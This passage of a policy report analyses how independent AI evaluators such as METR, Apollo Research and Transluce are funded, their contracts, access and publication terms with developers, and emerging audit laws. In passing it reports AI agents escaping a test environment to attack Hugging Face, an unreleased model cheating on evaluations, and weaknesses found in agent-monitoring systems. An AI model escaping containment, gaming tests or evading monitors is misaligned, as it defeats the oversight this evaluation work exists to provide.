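Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This removes the donor's personal profit, but a charity that keeps shares in a developer has more to give away when the developer's value rises, and the evaluators it supports could benefit too. Selling the shares and spreading the money across other investments would mostly solve this problem.

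The direction of a donor's influence is also hard to predict. Bak-Coleman worries that the evaluators are too close to the industry, while the Stanford Review complains that some of the same people want to slow it down. The Review reports that Guidelight gave organisational support to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which 1,300 employees of American frontier laboratories asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. According to AFP, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has described organisations tied to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Supporting groups that call for a slowdown would be an unlikely way to protect an investment in AI, unless the investor expected the rules to hurt rivals more.

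The financial links are well documented, but they are weak evidence that anyone has softened a finding. A comparison of what evaluators with and without these donors concluded about the same model would be better evidence. Nobody appears to have done this, and it would be difficult because evaluators rarely run the same tests with the same access.

Evaluators' own rules tend not to cover this problem. METR says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The rule as stated there does not mention investors, although an investor may have far more money at stake than a junior engineer.

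### How much the share changes

Money from donors with stakes in developers affects the dependence share most directly. Consider a hypothetical evaluator with an income of $10 million. Developers pay it $1 million, a foundation gives it $6 million, and donors with no stake in AI companies give the rest. The foundation's money comes from one person, who holds 5% of their wealth in shares of a developer that the evaluator tests.

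| How to treat the foundation's $6 million | Amount that counts as developer money | Dependence share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the donor's shares | $1 million | 10% |
| Count the grant in proportion to the donor's shares | $1.3 million | 13% |
| Count the whole grant | $7 million | 70% |

Counting the whole grant treats the donor as the developer, which is too harsh if the shares are a small part of the donor's wealth. The proportional method seems more reasonable, but influence may not rise in proportion to the shareholding. A donor with five per cent of a very large fortune in the company may still care what happens to it.

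The pass-through share changes only if a tie to a charity disqualifies the recipient. The guaranteed minimum for the AI Safety Fund was $2.8 million, or 23%, for seven second-round projects. Two of those projects went to SecureBio and FAR.AI, which have both received money from Coefficient Giving. If that disqualifies them, the guaranteed minimum falls to $1.6 million, or 13%, for the other five. That is the round's $5.2 million minus the $600,000 maximum for each of the six excluded recipients. The minimum could fall further if any of the remaining five have similar donors.

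A rule this strict would be hard to apply across the field. Evaluators that gave up philanthropic money would need other income, and for many the most obvious source is developers.

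## Evaluators' own accounts: where their income comes from

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do autonomously, refuses cash from the companies whose models it tests and relies almost entirely on donations. Apollo Research, which tests some of the same companies' models for deception, asks them to pay the market rate. Both can pass the basic test of independence, but only Apollo would appear in a record of developers' payments. The pass-through share can therefore be low because evaluators refuse money as well as because developers are reluctant to pay.

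### METR's income in 2024

ProPublica's summary of METR's tax filing, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists METR's 2024 revenue as $13,639,155. Donors contributed $13,603,035 (99.7%), and the remaining $36,120 was investment income. METR reported nothing under program services, where nonprofits normally record fees for their work.

These figures are consistent with METR's statement that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. They don't prove it, because the summary does not list the donors and a gift from an AI company would count as a contribution. If the statement is correct, METR's dependence share for 2024 was 0% of cash income.

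METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and kept a surplus of $5,404,631. Its net assets at the end of the year were the same amount, which suggests that it started the year with none. This is consistent with its separation from its parent, the Alignment Research Center, in December 2023. Because the separation was so recent, the 2024 figures may not be typical.

METR names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. The Packard Foundation and Eric Schmidt also helped finance the AI Safety Fund, so some donors support evaluators both directly and through a fund that developers set up. A small part of METR's income comes from advising the European AI Office under contract. METR reported no program revenue for 2024, so those payments probably began later.

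A widely read post alleged that METR depends financially, through Dustin Moskovitz's foundations, on his Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. METR's list of supporters does not name those foundations, though it ends with "many others".

METR now accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It was previously open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Its founder, Beth Barnes, listed this among METR's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. Under that rule, people whose salaries and shares depended on developers could have provided nearly half of METR's income, even if the companies themselves gave nothing.

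### Commitments and money received

In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is more than five times its 2024 revenue, but the two figures are not comparable because the revenue is income METR has recorded, while the $71 million is money that donors have promised and may pay over several years. Protos doubled the $71 million to an "annualized" $142 million, which assumes that METR will raise as much again in the next six months.

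METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. At that rate, $15 million a year in total, the new commitments would last almost five years. METR will probably spend faster, because it has since taken on more work, including investigating AI incidents.

Promised funding can differ from a year's income, as it did with an earlier commitment to METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for work at METR. METR's revenue from all sources that year was $13.6 million, so at least $3.4 million of the promised money must have arrived in another year or through another organisation.

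The Audacious Project is a group of philanthropic funders that includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. None of the members named by RAND (2024) is an AI developer. Their money was meant partly to pay for tests of each new generation of frontier models before release. In 2024, philanthropists were therefore paying for a kind of evaluation that the developers' own AI Safety Fund had excluded from its first-round grants, which covered only models already released.

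Money may no longer be what limits METR. Barnes wrote in her earlier post that fundraising held back recruitment to some degree, because METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers. By 2026 she was saying the problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR then had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, nearly twice the roughly $268,000 that the best-paid person in its 2024 filing earned from METR and related organisations. Developers give METR no cash, but the salaries they offer researchers help determine what its work costs.

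### Free model use

METR does accept free use of developers' models, and a theft in March 2026 gave a rare indication of how much that support can be worth. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an API key, the credential that lets a program use a model, and used a large amount of credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the credits had a commercial value of about $600,000 and were used over three weeks. A developer had supplied them for free.

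METR's supply of free credits was evidently generous. METR said that it had trouble telling the thieves' usage from its own, because its researchers routinely generate heavy traffic, and that it had no way to cap spending on keys with free credits. The amount the thieves used does not show how much METR itself uses.

METR's dependence share changes if free credits count as income. Let $V$ be the commercial value of the credits it uses in a year. With cash income at the 2024 level and no developer cash, the share in per cent is

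$$100 \times \frac{V}{13.6 + V}$$

with $V$ in millions of dollars. METR has not published $V$, so the amounts below are only illustrations.

| Value of credits used in a year | METR's dependence share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $0.6 million, the amount stolen | 4% |
| $3 million | 18% |
| $10.4 million, the thieves' rate kept up for a year | 43% |

The top of this range is probably far too high. Credits also give a developer less influence over an evaluator than cash does. METR cannot pay salaries with them, and if a developer withdrew them, METR could buy access to the company's public models at the normal price, though not to its unreleased ones.

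### The unpaid report on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents coordinated the attack, which lasted several days. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor.

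The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a page from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), reproduces a summary saying that METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy. METR's donors therefore bore the cost. If all three investigators worked on all six days, their 18 days of work were worth about $35,000 at METR's highest advertised salary. Analysing the evidence and writing a 91-page report would have added to the cost.

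Because the evaluator refused a fee, a count of developers' payments would record this investigation as zero, although it was one of the most prominent pieces of outside scrutiny that year. OpenAI still set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on the company's own account to judge how well it handled the incident.

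The brief may have been narrow for good reasons. Three people could not have investigated everything in six days on site, and the agents' behaviour is the subject METR knows best. But METR would have had the same brief even if it had charged a fee.

### Evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research, which began in 2023 as a nonprofit project, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay "fair market value". It wants evaluation to develop like larger, established industries, which requires evaluators to earn a proper income from their work. Apollo describes this as its current policy and does not rule out other ways of paying once the field has matured.

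Apollo refuses pay that depends on results, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation, and turns down work that would misrepresent its research. These rules deal with the most obvious ways a client could buy a favourable report.

Fair market value is hard to define when only a few companies buy frontier evaluations and the prices are confidential. Apollo's published norms include no prices and no total for its income from developers, so the share of its income that comes from them could be anything from modest to very high.

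SecureBio receives philanthropic grants and income from licensing deals of undisclosed value. Its terms with Anthropic are more restrictive than METR's because it needs the company's permission to publish the narrow reviews it carries out there, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Transluce is a nonprofit too, while Irregular and Vals AI are private companies. Irregular sells security testing to AI developers, and in September 2025 it announced $80 million from investors. Vals AI publishes rankings of models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work. Private companies generally don't have to publish anything like METR's tax filing, so outsiders have much less information about their income.

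| Evaluator | Cash from developers | Other support or business | Dependence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Free model use; laptops and office space at Anthropic | 0% of cash income in 2024 |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for the market rate | Grant from the AI Safety Fund | Unknown, probably above zero |
| SecureBio | Licenses evaluations to laboratories | Grants from the AI Safety Fund; training datasets supplied to laboratories | Unknown |
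| Transluce | Unknown | Selected by OpenAI as an assessor | Unknown |
| Irregular | Sells security testing | Backed by investors | Unknown, probably high |
| Vals AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Investors want an evaluator to grow, whereas a donor may be satisfied with a good report. If the evaluator's most likely customers are developers, it needs more of their business each year to grow, even if it could survive on the investors' money for some time.

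An evaluator can take developers' money and still publish good accounts of its income. Epoch AI has contracts with developers but itemises many of its grants. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR assigns information about its funding and its relationships with laboratories to one of six confidentiality levels. The lowest level is "public", so the policy is not evidence of hidden donors, but it does mean that METR's published list may be incomplete.

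### How refusals lower the share

Suppose developers set aside $10 million for ten outside evaluations at $1 million each, and all ten evaluators pass the basic test of independence. If four of them do the work but refuse payment, independent evaluators receive $6 million and the pass-through share is 60%. The share would also be 60% if the developers had declined to pay those four, so payments alone do not show whether evaluators refused the money or developers withheld it.

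Whether a developer offered to pay distinguishes fees that an evaluator refused from fees that the developer withheld. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, so METR probably declined payment there. That statement does not cover other developers. If a developer turned down an evaluator's request for payment, that would be evidence of withholding, but neither side has much reason to publicise such a case.

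Of the six evaluators in the table, only METR is known to refuse developers' money. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit not in the table, also refuses it. Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular all do business with developers. The selection effect is therefore real, but the evidence for it comes from very few organisations.

One organisation's refusal to take developers' money can still noticeably lower the total. If developers had paid for all of METR's work in 2024, they would have given it $8.2 million, close to the $9.2 million the AI Safety Fund awarded in its two rounds. That is an upper limit, because METR also does general research and advises governments. If a quarter of its spending went on work a developer might have commissioned, its refusal kept about $2 million out of the total.

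Refusals matter much less for a grant fund that receives more applications than it can fund. The AI Safety Fund received over 100 proposals for 11 grants in its second round. If an evaluator had declined to apply on principle, another applicant would have received the grant and the fund would have paid out the same amount. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain why the fund's pass-through share is below 100%.

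They can also make other evaluators more dependent. If the developers in the example above divided the unclaimed $4 million among the six evaluators that accept payment, each would receive about $1.67 million instead of $1 million. If each also had $1 million from other sources, its dependence share would rise from 50% to 62.5%.

Developers may themselves require that evaluators take no payment from them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic says its outside evaluators should be independent of it, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. Strictly applied, that condition would reduce the pass-through share for this work to zero, even if the evaluators were excellent. Anthropic does not seem to apply it that strictly, since it has also approached Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

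The same problem arises if a critic counts evaluators as independent only when they take no developer money. The pass-through share is then zero by definition, no matter how much developers pay or how good the evaluations are. The share is informative only if evaluators paid by developers can qualify as independent.

### How the flows compare

The largest known sums come from donors and investors. The amounts in the table cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would be misleading.

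| Source of money | Recipient | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR, in six months of 2026 | About $71 million | Promised |
| Investors | Irregular, 2025 | $80 million | Announced |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI, 2025–26 | $34.6 million | Awarded |
| Donors | METR, 2024 | $13.6 million | Recorded as income |
| Developers and philanthropists | AI Safety Fund grantees, both rounds | $9.2 million | Awarded |
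| Founders Pledge | FAR.AI's Integrity Team | $500,000 | Awarded |
| Founders Pledge | Apart Research | $200,000 | Awarded |
| Developers | Evaluators under contract | Unknown | Unknown |

The commitments to METR alone are nearly eight times the AI Safety Fund's awards, and part of the fund's money also came from philanthropists. These figures don't show whether philanthropy pays for more evaluation than developers do, because nobody outside the companies knows the value of their contracts. Thirty contracts would total $3 million if they averaged $100,000, but would exceed METR's new commitments if they averaged $2.5 million.

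Philanthropic money is also unevenly spread. The Founders Pledge grant to FAR.AI pays for manipulation tests the team is developing for the EU AI Office. An earlier FAR.AI test found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. METR's commitments are 142 times the size of the FAR.AI grant, so it can turn down a developer's fee more easily than a small team whose next grant may be worth a few months' salaries.

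### Dependence on access and future business

Critics can reasonably object that refusing a fee does not make an evaluator independent, because it still needs the developer to give it access. METR's record supports this objection. METR's *Featured Research* labels each evaluation as a partnership or as having no company involvement. It names the models tested in 11 evaluations dated between March 2023 and June 2025. Eight of these were partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run.

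Reliance on particular companies may have grown since then. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes eight reviews, tests and red-teaming exercises that each focused on a single developer, six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose much of this work, even though its dependence share would remain zero.

Barnes accepts part of the objection. She wrote that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. METR responds by disclosing conflicts it cannot remove and relying on a wide range of donors. It has also published findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet. In March 2026, a METR researcher reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and Anthropic later gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its employees. METR also found that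 an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on evaluations.

These cases are encouraging, but the criticism was fairly easy for developers to accept. A company benefits from learning about flaws in its monitoring and can usually fix them without delaying a product. A finding that a flagship model was too dangerous to release would harm the developer far more, and would better test whether criticism affects evaluators' access.

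If METR lost access, it would be in a stronger position than most evaluators because it could still pay its staff from donations and keep testing public models. Apollo could lose a client's fees along with access to the client's models. A developer that found one evaluator too critical could also give more of the work to another. Anthropic, for example, has approached SecureBio, Hugging Face and Faculty as well as METR and Accenture.

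## Contracts: how developers pay evaluators and on what terms

Developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluators. In November 2025, OpenAI explained how it pays outside assessors and published excerpts from its agreements with them.

OpenAI offers every assessor cash for the work, help with the cost of using the model (through API credits, for example), or both. The company says payment never depends on the results, which is one of the conditions in the basic test of independence. It does not say how much it pays, how many assessors accept, or how the total divides between cash and credits.

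### What OpenAI's contract excerpts require

The evaluator, called the "Supplier" in the excerpts, may use its work for research, academic publication or education, but not commercially. It needs OpenAI's written permission to disclose the company's confidential information and its written approval before publishing anything.

The ban on commercial use prevents evaluators from selling their findings to other customers. A bank or insurer, for example, might pay to read a detailed safety assessment of a model it planned to rely on. With income from such sales, an evaluator would need less of the developer's money.

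OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the contract excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so an evaluator has to trust the company not to refuse publication for other reasons.

The approval requirement matters for the pass-through share because an independent evaluator must control its own conclusions. If needing approval to publish means that an evaluator lacks that control, none of the money paid on these terms counts toward the share. All of it might count if an evaluator is disqualified only when the developer actually blocks or changes a report, but this is hard to check because the public may never hear of a report that OpenAI declined to approve.

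Confidential information also includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". The fee is normally one of those terms, so an evaluator that published it without permission would break the contract. Anyone adding up OpenAI's payments would therefore need the company's help, unless every evaluator broke its contract. The excerpt requires the evaluator to keep the terms confidential but does not stop OpenAI from publishing the figures.

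Secrecy about fees also weakens evaluators such as Apollo when they negotiate, and it prevents donors from seeing whether a grant pays for work that a developer would otherwise have bought.

One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, and allows disclosures that a law or court requires. An evaluator that OpenAI paid in 2024 might now be free to reveal its fee, if its contract had the two-year limit. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one agreement, so it is unclear how many evaluators have this limit in their contracts. OpenAI can also agree to disclosure. Transluce, for example, has published the payment terms of its embedded pilot at the company.

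### What API credits are worth

Free model use costs a developer much less than its list price, which is what a customer would pay. In an invented example, a developer announces $1 million in API credits for one evaluator, valued at list price. The evaluator uses $400,000 of the credits and the rest expire. Answering its requests costs the developer a quarter of the list price, or $100,000. The evaluator also spends $300,000, covered by donors, on salaries for the people who design the tests and analyse the results.

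| What counts as support | Amount | Share of the announced $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Credits granted, at list price | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| Credits used, at list price | $400,000 | 40% |
| Credits used, at the developer's computing cost | $100,000 | 10% |
| Cash for the evaluator's staff | $0 | 0% |

The choice of value also changes who seems to have paid for most of the evaluation. The developer covered 57% of the $700,000 total at list price, but only 25% of the $400,000 total at its own computing cost, with donors covering the other 75%.

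Neither value is always right. If the developer's data centres are full, it gives up close to the list price, because each free request displaces one a customer would have paid for. If it has spare capacity, it gives up much less. The evaluator may value the credits differently. If it would have bought only $150,000 of model use with its own money, the credits saved it $150,000 and let it run some extra tests it would not have paid for. An unreleased model has no list price, because customers cannot buy it.

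The dependence share also changes with how the credits are valued. If the invented evaluator has $2 million in cash income, all from donors, its dependence on the developer is 17% when the credits it used are valued at list price and 5% when they are valued at computing cost.

Some credits go to work other than evaluation. METR says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free model use for its "evaluations, research, and engineering". Only the model use for evaluations clearly belongs in $E$, the part of the money spent on evaluation, and METR would have to record that use separately to show how large it was.

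A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by reporting cash and credits separately and stating how many of the credits evaluators used.

### Who pays for the embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, and its arrangements with METR and SecureBio on 15 October. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. The developer picked the evaluator in all seven cases.

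| Arrangement | Who pays | The work | Who sets the scope | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies hardware, office space and access | Risk assessments by six staff | Division of control unclear; Anthropic puts some information off limits | Its findings without approval, after narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Undisclosed | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope under Anthropic's first tier of access | Only what Anthropic approves |
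| Anthropic and Faculty (owned by Accenture) | Anthropic; fee undisclosed | Model evaluations, red teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests | Details not settled at the announcement | Less than METR; exact terms unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Undisclosed | Whether models try to subvert human control, studied by six staff for four months | Both, through agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, after redactions |
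| OpenAI and METR | METR's donors | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring | OpenAI selects the run; METR sets priorities within it | Findings, after redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on further access | Results on released models only, after redactions |
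| OpenAI and Goodfire | Undisclosed | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | Findings as the work progresses |

Anthropic's payment to Accenture is the only cash payment from a developer that either side has confirmed. METR refuses payment in both of its arrangements, and Transluce accepts none for its pilot. There appears to be no public information on whether SecureBio, Apollo and Goodfire are paid, or how much. Apollo generally charges for its work, so OpenAI probably pays it. SecureBio has sold licences to developers, but those deals are not evidence that it was paid for this review.

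The one confirmed payment would probably fail the stricter test of independence because Accenture does other business with Anthropic. That would leave independent evaluators with no confirmed cash from these seven arrangements. Apollo's fee alone could change that. Apollo's 24 person-months would cost about $1 million in salaries at the highest rate METR advertises, before overheads. Apollo may pay less than METR, but a $1 million fee would be nearly a fifth of what the AI Safety Fund awarded in its second round.

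METR's donors bear a similar cost for its work at Anthropic. Six people working there full time on METR's highest advertised salary would cost them about $3 million a year. Anthropic provides some laptops, desks and staff time, and shares secrets that may be valuable to it. In return, it gets an assessment it can cite publicly.

The Accenture deal could be much larger. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. It does not say how much of Anthropic's investment Accenture will receive as fees. If 1% of Anthropic's $1 billion went to independent evaluators, they would get $10 million, more than the AI Safety Fund awarded across both of its rounds.

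Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than funding its own evaluator, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, also won a second-round grant from the AI Safety Fund as Faculty AI. If the stricter test excludes both Faculty and SecureBio, the fund's guaranteed minimum drops to $1.6 million, or 13%.

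Anthropic asks evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally, which still allows paid work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A large consultancy could charge a substantial fee and still meet the financial condition, because one client makes up little of its income. A small nonprofit could fail it with a much smaller contract. The condition therefore favours firms of Accenture's size, although such firms are also more likely to have other business with a developer.

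### Who sets the scope

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still have little say over what it examines. Transluce, a nonprofit, will have access to a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one used only internally. It may also read the models' written reasoning and transcripts of earlier tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

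OpenAI gave METR more freedom but a narrower subject. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, but METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This freedom suits a search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests have missed, since nobody can specify such behaviour in advance. The run is OpenAI's largest to date, but METR's findings won't show whether other runs had the same problems.

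Apollo's limits matter especially because Apollo had recently argued for much broader access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) said that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, and called for access equivalent to an employee's.

Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI does cover model development. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on training, evaluations and internal use of the models. But access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they might make the company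 look bad.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers "based on what each evaluation needs". Tying access to the task is a reasonable way to protect secrets if the task is well defined, but it works less well for an open-ended search, where an evaluator may not know what it needs until it has looked around.

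### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first, but Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after its current review.

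Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, illustrates how much a company can withhold without a veto. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

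Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that might help other developers move faster. Such redactions are hard to avoid on this subject, because the best evidence of how quickly a laboratory is progressing is often what its rivals most want to know. Readers therefore have to take more on trust from METR than from an ordinary research paper. They at least know that information was removed, which they might not under a contract that also kept the redactions secret.

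OpenAI's terms with Apollo similarly allow OpenAI to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

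Transluce faces a stricter limit, since it can test an internal model but can't publish the results. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers may act on a finding that the public never sees. That part of the work is worth much less to a donor who funds evaluation to inform the public.

Evaluators that refuse payment do not always get more freedom. METR and Transluce both refuse it, but METR has the best publication terms at Anthropic, while Transluce accepted the ban on publishing results about internal models. METR's reputation and its earlier reviews for Anthropic may explain its terms better than its refusal of payment does.

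### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, before most of these agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter setting out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. They cover evaluators' independence, the use of several evaluators with different expertise, openness, protection from retaliation, and access. The Forum's members are evaluators and would benefit from some of these conditions, above all secure funding, but many academics who would not benefit also signed the letter.

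OpenAI's rule against paying for particular results satisfies one part of the letter's independence condition. The letter also rules out other significant business with the developer. That probably excludes Accenture, and it might exclude Goodfire if OpenAI pays Goodfire for help with its training runs. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, so OpenAI doesn't own the company.

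Both companies have hired evaluators with different specialities, as the Forum wanted, but it is less clear whether those evaluators may compare findings. The Forum asks developers to encourage evaluators to explain where they disagree with each other and with company staff, which would be difficult if each had seen different confidential material.

The Forum's openness condition allows redactions that protect intellectual property, privacy, security or public safety, as long as the redaction process has a time limit. Transluce's terms with OpenAI include direct access to the board committee, which the Forum also wants. The ban on publishing results from internal models looks harder to reconcile with the openness condition, because the ban covers whole findings, not just confidential details.

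The Forum also wants evaluators to be confident that they will stay funded even if they reach unwelcome conclusions. None of the seven arrangements appears to guarantee this. METR and Transluce have some protection because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic pays their staff. Apollo has less protection if OpenAI pays it, because it could finish the pilot in good standing and still lose the next contract.

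METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the Forum's access condition. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. The Forum lets companies withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, but not their own designs. Anthropic could reply that the Forum asks only for the access that staff doing comparable risk assessments have, and that METR has roughly that. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's.

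The Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations in general. The Forum names METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters. Transluce will use the standard to report the conditions of its pilot. Until it publishes that report, readers can judge its compliance only from the written terms it agreed with OpenAI.

### What limited access does to the value of the money

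Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage someone who wants to report a problem quietly.

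Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him. He says embedded auditing works only if auditors really have employee-level access, rather than being hired to do a specific job. This condition applies to unpaid evaluators as well as paid ones. A researcher's salary is the same whether or not they can read the developer's Slack, so with less access the same money buys less evidence, and the pass-through share would not reflect the difference.

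Narrow work can still be valuable, since an evaluator with a precise question and the right data may learn more in six weeks than one who spends months reading messages. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and thinks they will do valuable investigations, but says the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first point is fair if "standards" means settled ones written specifically for embedded work, but the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. How useful this is depends on how often OpenAI agrees. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved, which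 it declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

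## Reporting rules and what they reveal about payments

OpenAI's contracts prevent evaluators from revealing their fees without its permission. A law could get around this by requiring developers to report what they pay. Four American state laws, a federal bill and a European code deal with outside evaluation of AI, but none requires a developer to publish what it pays evaluators.

Calculating the shares from public records would require the evaluator's name, its fee, its other ties to the developer, and the developer's total spending on evaluation. The table shows how much of this each rule would supply.

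| Rule | Status | Evaluator's name | Fee | Other ties | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Goes to the EU's AI Office | No | Only if the developer mentions them when explaining its choice | No |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria for evaluators due by January 2028 | No | No | Evaluators report changes in their funding | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by January 2029 | Public list of auditors, without their clients | No | Banned if they would impair independence | No |
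| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from January 2028 | Audit staff named in a public report | No | Conflicts of interest in the same report | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Probably only the extent of outsiders' involvement | No | No | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Goes to the regulator; audit staff named publicly | No | Evaluators would report their funding to the regulator | No |

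### Illinois and New York

Illinois requires the most disclosure of the three states. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), calls it the first American law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

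Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The audit report must list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Readers should therefore learn who carried out the audit and what conflicts they had, but not what the audit cost.

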